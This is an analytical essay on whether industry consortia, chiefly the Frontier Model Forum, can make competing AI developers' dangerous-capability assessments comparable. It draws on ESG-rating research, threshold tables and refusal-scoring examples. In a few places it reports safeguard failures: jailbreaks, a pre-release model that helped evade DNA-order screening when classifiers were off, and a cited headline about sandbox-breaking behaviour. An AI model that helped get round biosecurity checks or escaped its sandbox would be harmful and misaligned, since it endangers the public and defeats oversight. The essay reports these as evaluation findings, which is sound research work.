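# Can voluntary industry consortia produce comparable risk assessments across competing firms?

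## What makes two firms' risk assessments comparable

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, assess the dangers of their own products. Around each release, they test the model for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They publish the results in a document called a system card or model report. A hospital group choosing between two models, an insurer pricing a policy or a regulator with only a few inspectors wants to compare two system cards to see which model is riskier.

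At present, voluntary industry consortia mostly cannot produce comparable risk assessments across competing firms. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) starts from the premise that readers have no reliable way to compare results from different sources. It describes a monitoring tool that covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found that developers had not yet settled on common norms for what to disclose.

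Competing firms may be able to make their risk assessments comparable by working out their methods together. A consortium here means a body that competing firms join by choice and fund to do shared work on safety, such as the Frontier Model Forum in AI. A risk assessment is a firm's judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from a product are, with the evidence behind it. Two assessments are comparable when a difference between their results reflects a difference in risk and not in method. This definition rules out two system cards in which one model looks safer only because its developer set an easier test, as well as two that agree by luck.

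### What has to match

Any single test score depends on many choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 28 questions about those choices for system cards that report chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from April to June 2025. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the cards are still good examples of detailed reports on similar dangers that are hard to compare.

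For their risk assessments to be comparable, two firms need to assess the same harm. "Biological risk" might mean helping a beginner grow a known pathogen or helping a trained virologist design a new one, and a model could be good at one and useless at the other. The Opus 4 card included a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but gave no sample question. As Reed and colleagues point out, a reader cannot tell whether those questions tested factual recall or planning.

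Comparable assessments also require the same test format. All three cards gave results on some variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the non-profit SecureBio asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio's recommended format, published after the o3 card, requires the model to pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format hid this improvement, probably because both models had reached its ceiling. o3 also scored 15 points lower on the harder format (though the question set differed slightly), so a reader who compared OpenAI's 59% with a rival's score on that format would mistake some of this drop for a difference between models.

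Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, access to tools or extra training. A low score can mean a weak model or weak elicitation. None of the three cards described elicitation in full, so an outsider could not tell which.

Comparing two firms' assessments also requires knowing whether each firm tested its model with safeguards on. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on measures what an ordinary user could get out of it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only results with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. Both measurements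 are useful, but readers can infer very little about one from the other.

A score also needs a baseline. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the same chart. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than the model had. Some developers prefer to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and rival models already make possible. Two firms can therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions if one measures its total risk and the other measures only what it adds to the risk from models competitors have already released.

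Firms can reach different verdicts from identical scores because each sets its own capability thresholds, the levels at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Many developers publish such a policy, called a frontier AI framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Developers sometimes leave a threshold undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer on a group of capabilities for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". If one firm announces that its model is below its threshold and another announces that its model is above, the second model could easily be the less capable of the two.

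Harm, test, elicitation, safeguards, baseline and threshold all concern what a firm did, while reporting and checking determine whether outsiders can know. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of 23 checklist items were at least partly satisfied by one or more of the three cards, but no single card came close to satisfying all 16. The best-documented test in the Gemini card met 5 of 19 applicable items, and the best in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23. The cards also had different gaps. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human baseline, while the other two firms gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

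McCaslin and colleagues say their standard covers how a test is reported, not how good it is, so a developer could satisfy every item on the checklist with a poor test. Readers of a public document also can't see what the firm left out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that users, insurers, investors and policymakers therefore need third-party assessment, meaning testing or review by a body the developer does not control. They distinguish four levels of assurance by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. They say the best current practice in AI reaches only the lowest level, and the two highest are not yet technically feasible. If two assessments match except that one was checked more thoroughly, that one deserves more confidence, but a buyer has no obvious way to convert the difference in confidence into a difference in risk.

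### Scope, measurement and weight

No one seems to have measured which of these mismatches most reduces comparability in AI risk assessments, but a study from finance examines a similar problem. Investors buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, which covers matters such as carbon emissions, treatment of workers and board independence. Several agencies sell these ratings, and their ratings disagree a great deal. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) identifies where the disagreement comes from.

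"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" compares the 2014 ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies, along with the 709 indicators the agencies used to build them. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A stricter statistic for inter-rater agreement (how often different assessors give the same case the same score) was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions.

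The analysis treats a rating as a weighted sum. The researchers sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories such as water, corruption and product safety, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score. The rating that agency $k$ gives to company $f$ is then approximately

$$R_{fk} = \sum_j w_{kj}\, C_{fkj}$$

where $C_{fkj}$ is the agency's score for the company in category $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is the weight the agency puts on that category. The researchers estimated the weights by regression, and the simple sum reproduced the real ratings well, accounting for between 79% and 99% of their variation depending on the agency.

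Once ratings have this form, two agencies $a$ and $b$ can differ in three ways. Scope is the set of categories an agency covers at all. Measurement is the score it gives within a category that both cover. Weight is how much that category counts. For one company (dropping $f$ from the notation), the gap $R_a - R_b$ is the sum of

$$\Delta_{\text{scope}} = \sum_{\text{only } a} w_{aj} C_{aj} - \sum_{\text{only } b} w_{bj} C_{bj}$$

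$$\Delta_{\text{measurement}} = \sum_{\text{shared}} w^*_j \,(C_{aj} - C_{bj})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{weight}} = \sum_{\text{shared}} \left[ C_{aj}(w_{aj} - w^*_j) - C_{bj}(w_{bj} - w^*_j) \right]$$

Here $w^*$ is a single set of weights fitted jointly to both agencies. Using the same weights for both removes any difference in their priorities, so any remaining gap in the shared categories must come from the scores. In the working version of the paper, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) break down the gap for the mining company Barrick Gold, whose fitted ratings from two agencies differed by 1.60 standard deviations. Scope accounted for 0.41 of that, measurement for 0.77 and weight for 0.42.

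Across all pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. An alternative calculation put scope level with measurement, so the ranking of those two is a little uncertain, but weight was minor under both methods. Differences in priorities therefore explained little of the disagreement, though people arguing over ratings tend to focus on them. The agencies disagreed about the facts, sometimes even simple ones. For example, whether the same person chairs the board and runs the company is a matter of public record, but the agencies' scores on it correlated at only 0.59.

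The pattern was different for one pair of ratings, MSCI and KLD. Measurement contributed only 17% of their disagreement and scope 81%. The ratings firm MSCI owned KLD by 2014, and the two ratings probably drew on much the same underlying data. This is only one pair, but the result is what one would expect if common data removes most disagreement over measurement but not over what to include.

Credit ratings, by contrast, correlate across agencies at about 99%, a figure the researchers calculated for illustration by converting letter grades to whole numbers. A credit rating estimates the chance that a borrower will default, which can be checked against what happens. Berg (2025), in a later summary of the work, expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because there is no single measurable outcome to check them against. AI risk assessments look more like ESG ratings in this respect. The harms they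 are most concerned with are rare or have never happened, so events will seldom show which firm's method was better.

### One model, two totals

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose two firms assess the same model, score its danger from 0 to 100 in each category, and weight their categories equally. The numbers are invented.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 40 | 25 |
| Cyber | 20 | 20 |
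| Autonomy | not tested | 60 |
| Weight of each category | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |

The firms disagree substantially about how dangerous the model is in biology and about whether autonomy belongs in the assessment, but their totals are only 5 points apart because the two disagreements mostly cancel. Replacing Firm A's biology score with Firm B's lowers Firm A's total from 30 to 22.5, so the difference in measurement contributes −7.5 points. Adding the autonomy test and weighting the three categories equally then raises the total to 35, which is Firm B's total, so the wider scope contributes +12.5 points.

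(The formulas above cut the second step more finely. With Firm A's weights as the common set, autonomy adds 60/3 = +20 in scope, and the reduced weight on biology and cyber takes away 7.5. A different common set would move the split somewhat, though not the total.)

If Firm B had scored autonomy at 45, both totals would be 30, but the firms would disagree just as much about biology. A consortium whose members each published a single overall score could therefore report similar totals even if the members agreed on little about the individual risks. Scores by category are more informative, and the little evidence available on real models supports this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models on seven indicators and finds that their ranking depends on the indicator. Some open-weight models resisted repeated attacks better than all four closed models, but governance scores followed a different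 pattern. Of the 70 values, 13 are estimates, and the models were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only illustrative.

In the invented example, both firms assessed the same model, so the whole gap must come from method. Berg and colleagues could break down the disagreement among six agencies because all six had rated the same 924 companies. But each AI developer assesses its own model, so the assessor changes whenever the model does, and no statistical technique can then separate a riskier model from a stricter assessor. To tell them apart, either someone must hold the method fixed across firms or more than one assessor must examine the same model.

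Another reason to want the second assessor comes from Berg and colleagues, who found that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. They suspect it arises partly because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics. A developer that assesses only itself is an extreme case of this specialisation, and it also has a commercial interest in the result.

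### What firms can share

When a consortium announces a "shared approach", it may be offering any of several things, and they differ in how much comparability they buy.

The easiest thing for consortium members to share is a vocabulary, such as a definition of "elicitation" or a list of the harms that an assessment should cover. This mostly helps with scope. When Berg and colleagues rebuilt the ESG ratings with the same scope and weights for every agency, the correlations rose, but the differences in measurement remained, and these were the larger problem.

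Firms can also share a tool, such as a benchmark or testing software, but this does not guarantee comparable results. Three developers used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and their scores were not comparable because nothing required them to use the same question set and answer format.

A shared test procedure commits firms to the same questions, format, number of attempts, elicitation and state of the safeguards, so that two teams working apart should get the same score for the same model. Such a procedure is hard to write. An international network of government AI safety institutes, which have no models to sell, has tried, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one of its joint exercises, on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes tested two models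 in nine languages, had two other models judge the behaviour, and then brought in human annotators. They were still working on the procedure, and the organisers said they were more interested in what goes wrong in running such a test than in the scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises by the network, the last of them in July 2025.

Last, firms can share a judge, one assessor who applies the procedure to every firm's model and decides what the results mean. Only this addresses the rater effect, since a common judge's biases at least apply to every firm. It matters who designs the test as well as who runs it, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* records the two roles separately for each institute. Consortium members might well design a test together and then each run it internally. They would then share a procedure but not a judge, and the results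 would depend on each firm's care and candour.

### Free-riding, and being wrong together

Free-riding means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing a fair share. A developer free-rides on a safety consortium when its membership reassures customers but it leaves other members to pay for expensive tests and publish unflattering results.

Comparable assessments can also all be wrong. If every developer had used the single-answer format of the virology test, their scores would have been comparable, but all would have missed an improvement like the one from o1 to o3. Firms that share a method share its weaknesses, and lose the chance that a rival's different method will expose them. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The same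 objection applies to AI, where the tests are newer and the models change faster. It is strongest against a single permanent test, and weaker against a common procedure that its owners revise as models improve, running the old and new versions side by side for a while so that scores can be compared between them.

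## The Frontier Model Forum: shared guidance without shared thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which six large American technology companies work on the most severe risks from AI, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. In January 2026 it still had the same six members, which did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

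The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives three conditions for joining. A firm must show that it can build frontier models (roughly, the most capable ones) or deploy them at scale, have a track record of safety work, and clearly intend to contribute. The Forum's *Membership* page adds that members must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models. None of these conditions requires a particular method of assessment. The annual report also mentions no power to fine, suspend or expel a member. The Forum's bylaws may provide for expulsion, but the Forum has never set a testing standard that a member could break.

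Member firms pay for the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). Four of the six people on the 2025 board had job titles that mentioned policy, public affairs or something close (Anthropic's representative was head of global affairs). The founders promised an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds at the launch (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*), but the annual report lists only the members' representatives. Revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is enough to convene experts and write reports, but probably not to test every member's models.

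A separate $12 million research fund, financed by the four founders and several philanthropies, has done more to produce tests. Its grants supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used, but in different forms.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum after the fund began and do not appear among its backers, though they can use what it paid for. This is free-riding only in a weak sense, since SecureBio offers the virology test to safety teams and researchers generally, and any developer can read the Forum's reports for free. It would be more serious if a member benefited from the Forum's reputation without doing its share of the testing, but the Forum publishes no results that would let an outsider detect this.

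### The same scenarios, different thresholds

Members have made the most progress in agreeing on which harms to assess. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the six firms' frameworks and finds growing agreement on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. By its criteria, a risk belongs in a framework if the model adds to what existing tools allow, the harm could be severe and large, there is a credible path to it, and it could arrive suddenly or be irreversible.

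But the survey found only that every member's framework covers at least two of the three areas, so one member could leave out autonomy while another includes it. The hypothetical Firms A and B had the same mismatch in scope.

The Forum also gave its members a common vocabulary for thresholds. It calls an ordinary capability threshold an "enabling capability threshold". An "acceptable deployment threshold" is the test a firm then uses to decide whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The distinction is useful because two firms can agree that a model is dangerously capable but disagree about whether it is safe to release. However, these definitions don't set the level at which a capability becomes too dangerous.

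The best evidence that members share a threshold comes from biology. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025), the Frontier Model Forum reported an emerging industry consensus on one core threshold and offered initial guidance on deciding whether a model has reached it. But in its June survey, the Forum still said that the thresholds in members' frameworks varied.

The cyber thresholds show how both statements can be true. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports consensus on two scenarios: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. The table below condenses the thresholds the Forum listed there, as of January 2026. The last column gives the baseline each firm used when the Forum surveyed their frameworks in June 2025.

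| Firm | Cyber threshold | What the firm compares the model with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Material help to a moderately skilled attacker in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | A fixed 2023 baseline, for the assessment before safeguards |
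| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | May adjust security levels in light of widely available models |
| Meta | Any of three outcomes: automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, automated exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, or widespread damage from scaled-up scams | Existing tools, including rival frontier models |
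| Microsoft | Four levels; "High" is meaningful help to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks | Available tools, including models anyone can download |
| OpenAI | Two levels; "High" is removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similar system without comparable protection |

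Suppose a model can run long, convincing scams against thousands of people but can't break into a computer. On a plain reading, this model crosses Meta's third threshold, may reach only "Medium" at Microsoft, and falls short of OpenAI's "High". All three firms could report their results honestly, and a reader who compared only the verdicts would wrongly conclude that they had tested different models.

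Even where the scenarios match, firms describe the amount of help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and nobody has said how much that is. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in the cyber report that developers must use their own judgement here, and that this subjectivity may make safety benchmarks hard to compare across organisations. It suggests that a consensus on what "significant" means might be useful.

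### A baseline that moves

Firms disagree about baselines more than the last column of the table shows. A firm with a fixed baseline measures how much danger its model adds to the world as it was at some date. A firm with a moving baseline measures marginal risk, so its baseline includes competitors' recent releases. The Forum describes both approaches in its survey and recommends neither.

In a hypothetical example, a novice attacker had a 10% chance of success with the tools of 2023, and every firm requires stronger safeguards for a model that adds five percentage points or more. Five firms then release models in turn, and each model raises the chance by two points.

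| Release | Novice's chance of success | Added since 2023 | Added since the previous release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 14% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Third | 16% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Fourth | 18% | 8 points | 2 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 10 points | 2 points |

With a moving baseline, no firm ever reaches the threshold even though the danger doubles, which the Forum calls "risk creep". With a fixed baseline, the third firm reaches the threshold. If the third firm uses a fixed baseline and the fifth a moving one, the third will announce that its model needs stronger safeguards, while the fifth will announce that its more dangerous model does not.

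A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't account for changes in threats that are unrelated to AI. A moving baseline accounts for both, but one irresponsible release then loosens the standard for everyone.

In the Forum's survey, only Anthropic's framework had a fixed baseline. This 2023 baseline applied to Anthropic's initial assessment, but the company reserved the right to reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It promised to remain more conservative than that rival. OpenAI made a similar promise, and added that it would confirm before any adjustment that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

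To limit risk creep, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that each developer could commit to standards at least as strict as those currently prevailing, and share enough about its safeguards for others to do the same. This would help only if firms could tell whose safeguards were stricter, so the proposal, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises, depends on comparability that the firms don't have.

### Three kinds of test

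The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025, covers how firms test for dangerous abilities. The Forum calls it "a field-wide perspective, not a description of any single organization's methodologies", so a reader can't use it to find out what Google or Meta does.

The report divides assessments into three kinds. A relative assessment compares a new model with one the firm has already evaluated, mostly through automated benchmarks, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help attackers past an obstacle that experts think holds them back, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and can take a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. A threat simulation plays out a large part of an attack. For example, novices might attempt a harmless stand-in for the steps of making a biological weapon, some with the model and some without,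 and the difference in their success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps.

These methods differ greatly in the strength of their evidence. In a relative assessment, a model can pass because it is less capable than an earlier model that the firm judged safe, so the result is only as good as that earlier judgement. Two rivals using this method will normally compare their models with different reference points. A threat simulation gives more direct evidence, but it takes so many resources that the Forum doubts whether firms can run one for every model. It suggests running such studies periodically to estimate the risk from AI in general, and applying the results to representative models. If members ran such a study jointly on several firms' models, they would have a common reference point, though the report doesn't propose this.

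The developer chooses among the three kinds, and also chooses the benchmarks and the amount of elicitation. The Forum sensibly advises matching the elicitation a realistic attacker could manage, but two firms with different pictures of the attacker will put in different amounts of effort. All five sections on carrying out assessments begin by noting that developers may adapt the approaches to their own situations. The report adds that any method that rigorously connects evidence to conclusions "may be equally valid", and it leaves for future work the question of when a capability becomes concerning enough to need safeguards.

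The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public cyber benchmarks that its members cite in their reports, but only two are cited by more than one member. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary software engineering. Of the fifteen possible pairs among six firms, only six pairs share a benchmark on this list. The list is not exhaustive, so the true overlap may be larger. The Forum also warns that firms give their models different tools and prompts, which makes results hard to compare even on a common benchmark.

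### Who checks, and who sees the details

An outside assessor could fix part of this by running the same test on every firm's model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three reasons for hiring one. An assessor can confirm the developer's work, for instance by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. It can check whether the conclusions are robust by applying its own methods, as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research do. Or it can provide expertise that the developer's staff lack.

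Confirmation makes each firm's assessment more trustworthy but doesn't make assessments from different firms more comparable. If one assessor confirms that Firm A ran an easy test properly and another confirms that Firm B ran a hard test properly, the two scores still can't be compared. A robustness check could improve comparability if the same assessor used the same method on both models with similar access. But in the Forum's account, the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how deep the work should go. The Forum says that its report describes current practice, that prescribed standards don't yet exist, and that work remains to be done on standardised methods that would allow "meaningful comparisons across providers".

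Publishing more detail would also help, and here the Forum has a policy that cuts the other way. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, it sorts information about biological tests into three tiers:

- The public should normally get the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations.
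- Trusted networks, which include governments, selected researchers and other developers, can also have detailed methods, full threat models and the specifics of elicitation.
- Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets should stay with the developer and the few others who need them, such as evaluators or national security agencies.

The elicitation details that an outsider needs to interpret a low score are in the middle tier, so a firm could follow the brief fully and still withhold them from the public. The experts the Forum consulted disagreed on this point, and many wanted elicitation methods made public. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that firms might publish general facts, such as how many hours they spent on elicitation.

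Members do not always meet even the recommendations for the public tier. The brief recommends giving one example question from each benchmark, with any hazardous details removed. Reed and colleagues noted that Anthropic's Opus 4 card, published that spring, gave none for its private bioweapons questions. Anthropic broke no rule, since the Forum offers its recommendations as general guidance with exceptions.

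Competing firms in the Forum may know more about each other than the public knows about them. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as attempts to steal a model) and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on information sharing and incident reporting in May 2026.

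Under such an agreement, one firm can warn the others that a certain jailbreak works, or that its new model has become alarmingly good at hacking. These warnings are valuable and might change how a firm tests its own model. But to compare its assessment with a rival's, a firm would also need the rival's test questions, elicitation methods and scoring rules, which are not among the three categories. The reporting brief suggests that developers could share private test sets through networks such as the Forum. That would let one firm run another's test, but the public would still see neither the test nor the comparison. In the annual report, outsiders can see only the agreement's three categories and some examples, with no count of what members have exchanged.

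### Describing practice before standardising it

The Forum argues for describing practice first partly because the science is young. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top, and testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. For that reason the Forum is cautious even about asking firms to write down their methods in advance. A threshold agreed in 2023 might have tied all six firms to tests that were useless by 2025. Publishing a survey of current methods at least lets firms learn from each other, and the common vocabulary makes their disagreements easier to find.

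As with ESG ratings, this argument is weaker against a common test that its owners revise. Each firm could keep its preferred methods and also run one agreed procedure, with each version of the test fixing the questions and the amount of elicitation. This would add only modest extra work for automated benchmarks that take days to run. The results would show how much of the gap between two firms' scores came from their methods, though they would not amount to a full risk assessment.

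The firms also release their models in different ways. Meta's framework allows for releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after which anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. Other firms keep control of their models and can monitor customers or cut them off. Identical safeguards would make little sense across such products, so firms have good reason to set different thresholds for acceptable deployment. The reason for using different capability tests is less clear, because a company's release plans don't affect whether its model can find an unknown flaw in a piece of software, given the same tools and with its safeguards off.

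Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because a detailed account of how a tester got dangerous help from a model could show others how to do the same. The need for secrecy rules out public replication, but the Forum's own tiers allow developers to give detailed methods to trusted outsiders. An assessor with suitable security could examine several firms' methods, or run a common test on their models, and publish only the scores and its judgement of how comparable they were.

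A less flattering explanation is that no member has much to gain from agreeing to a threshold that might show its model to be the most dangerous. The members fund and oversee the Forum, and none of them has to change anything when a report describes what they already do. The Forum's publications don't prove that this is why it hasn't set shared thresholds. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, suggests that members will accept shared measurement in at least one narrow area.

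Still, the Forum has repeatedly warned that firms' results are hard to compare. It cited inconsistent benchmark scoring in April 2025, a lack of technical standards in August 2025, and unstandardised elicitation in February 2026. Between the August report and the end of July 2026, it published one more technical report and six issue briefs, three of which have "emerging" or "preliminary" in their titles.

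## What the Forum's members publish about their own models

The Frontier Model Forum's members have come closest to a shared threshold in biology, so their published assessments of biological and chemical weapons risk should be among the easiest to compare.

OpenAI and Anthropic take similar approaches to this danger, in that each sets a lower and a higher threshold. OpenAI calls its lower threshold High and its higher one Critical. A model reaches High if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", according to a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and its higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

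Both companies released new models in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the company's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and groups the biology tests by whether they bear on High or Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October, names the individual tests for a version of GPT-6 Astra that only approved laboratories can use. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release and published its findings in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

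Anthropic's November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable has the stricter safeguards and blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic described its weapons tests in the April card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. They included red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model; two uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model's help; and automated tests for each threshold. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2.

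| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Severe biological or chemical harm | Chemical and biological weapons, known or novel |
| Lower threshold | High: meaningful help to a novice | CB-1: help with known weapons |
| Higher threshold | Critical | CB-2: help with novel weapons |
| Tests | Questions on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge and virology; separate tests for Critical | Expert red teaming, two uplift trials, automated tests for each threshold (Mythos Preview) |
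| Elicitation | Most frequent of 32 answers on the hazardous-knowledge test (GPT-Rosalind-6) | Experts question the model, and trial participants work with it (Mythos Preview) |
| Safeguards | Some versions still refused questions; SecureBio also tested one with no biological safeguards | One underlying model with strict safeguards (Fable 5.2) or looser ones (Mythos 5.2) |
| Human baseline | Experts' 21.6% on the virology test, from SecureBio | People taking part in the uplift trials |
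| Testers | OpenAI, SecureBio, Sequitur Research and individual experts | Anthropic; the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR also tested the 5.2 models |
| Verdict | High (GPT-6.2 Astra) | CB-1 but not CB-2 (Opus 5) |

The two companies' lower thresholds and verdicts are similar enough for a buyer to use. Both lower thresholds concern people with little expertise, and both companies place their models between the lower and higher thresholds. A buyer can conclude that each company treats its model as able to give an amateur dangerous help.

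Readers can't use the verdicts to rank the models, though. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry, and it gave GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.2 the same label. Because one label covers three successive releases, it gives little information about how two rivals' models differ.

The higher thresholds are harder to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the recent changes to the company's policy. A "not CB-2" verdict from before the change might therefore mean something different from one made after it.

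The tests measure different things. A question set measures the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, while an uplift trial measures the difference in people's performance with and without the model. A model might answer every question correctly and still be bad at guiding a beginner through a procedure. Nobody has a formula for converting one result into the other.

There is one sign of convergence. OpenAI's October list includes a "multi-select" virology test, which suggests the company has dropped the single-answer format that hid o3's improvement over o1.

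### What a refusal is worth

Two testers who give the same model the same questions can get different scores if they treat its refusals differently. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%. When OpenAI gave no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%. A reader who saw only those scores would probably think GPT-Rosalind-6 knew much more biology.

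OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training may hide. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold for High on this test. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 30 and answers 52 of the other 70 correctly (the numbers are invented).

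| How the tester treats a refusal | Score |
| --- | --- |
| As a wrong answer | 52% |
| Leaves it out | 74% |
| As a correct answer | 82% |

Only the last rule puts this model above an 80% line. Each rule has a use. The 52% is closest to what an ordinary user would get, the 74% estimates the model's knowledge on the questions it answered, and the 82% is a cautious upper estimate of what someone could get with the refusals removed. But two firms that share the 80% line and use different rules can reach different verdicts on identical behaviour.

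Smaller differences in test setup can also make scores less comparable, even when a single assessor runs a single benchmark. In October, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published score on one of SecureBio's biology tests from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, GPT-6 Astra had used web search for the original score, while the other models in the comparison had not.

"Safeguards off" is also ambiguous. OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse dangerous requests and also runs classifiers, separate programs that block them. SecureBio tested an early version with the classifiers off and the trained refusals supposedly still working. When SecureBio asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the model refused only 2.1% of the time. Previous models had refused every request in the same setup. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all.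 SecureBio also tested a version with neither kind of protection. Two firms could therefore both report in their system cards that they tested a model without safeguards, when one had removed only the classifiers and the other had also removed the trained refusals.

### One assessor, two firms' models

SecureBio's results come closer to a comparison between firms than anything in the developers' own cards. On its chart for the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6.2 Astra is at the top with about 61%, alongside Claude Opus 5.5, and the expert baseline is 21.6%. One organisation scored both models and used the same rule for refusals, so differences between assessors don't affect the comparison.

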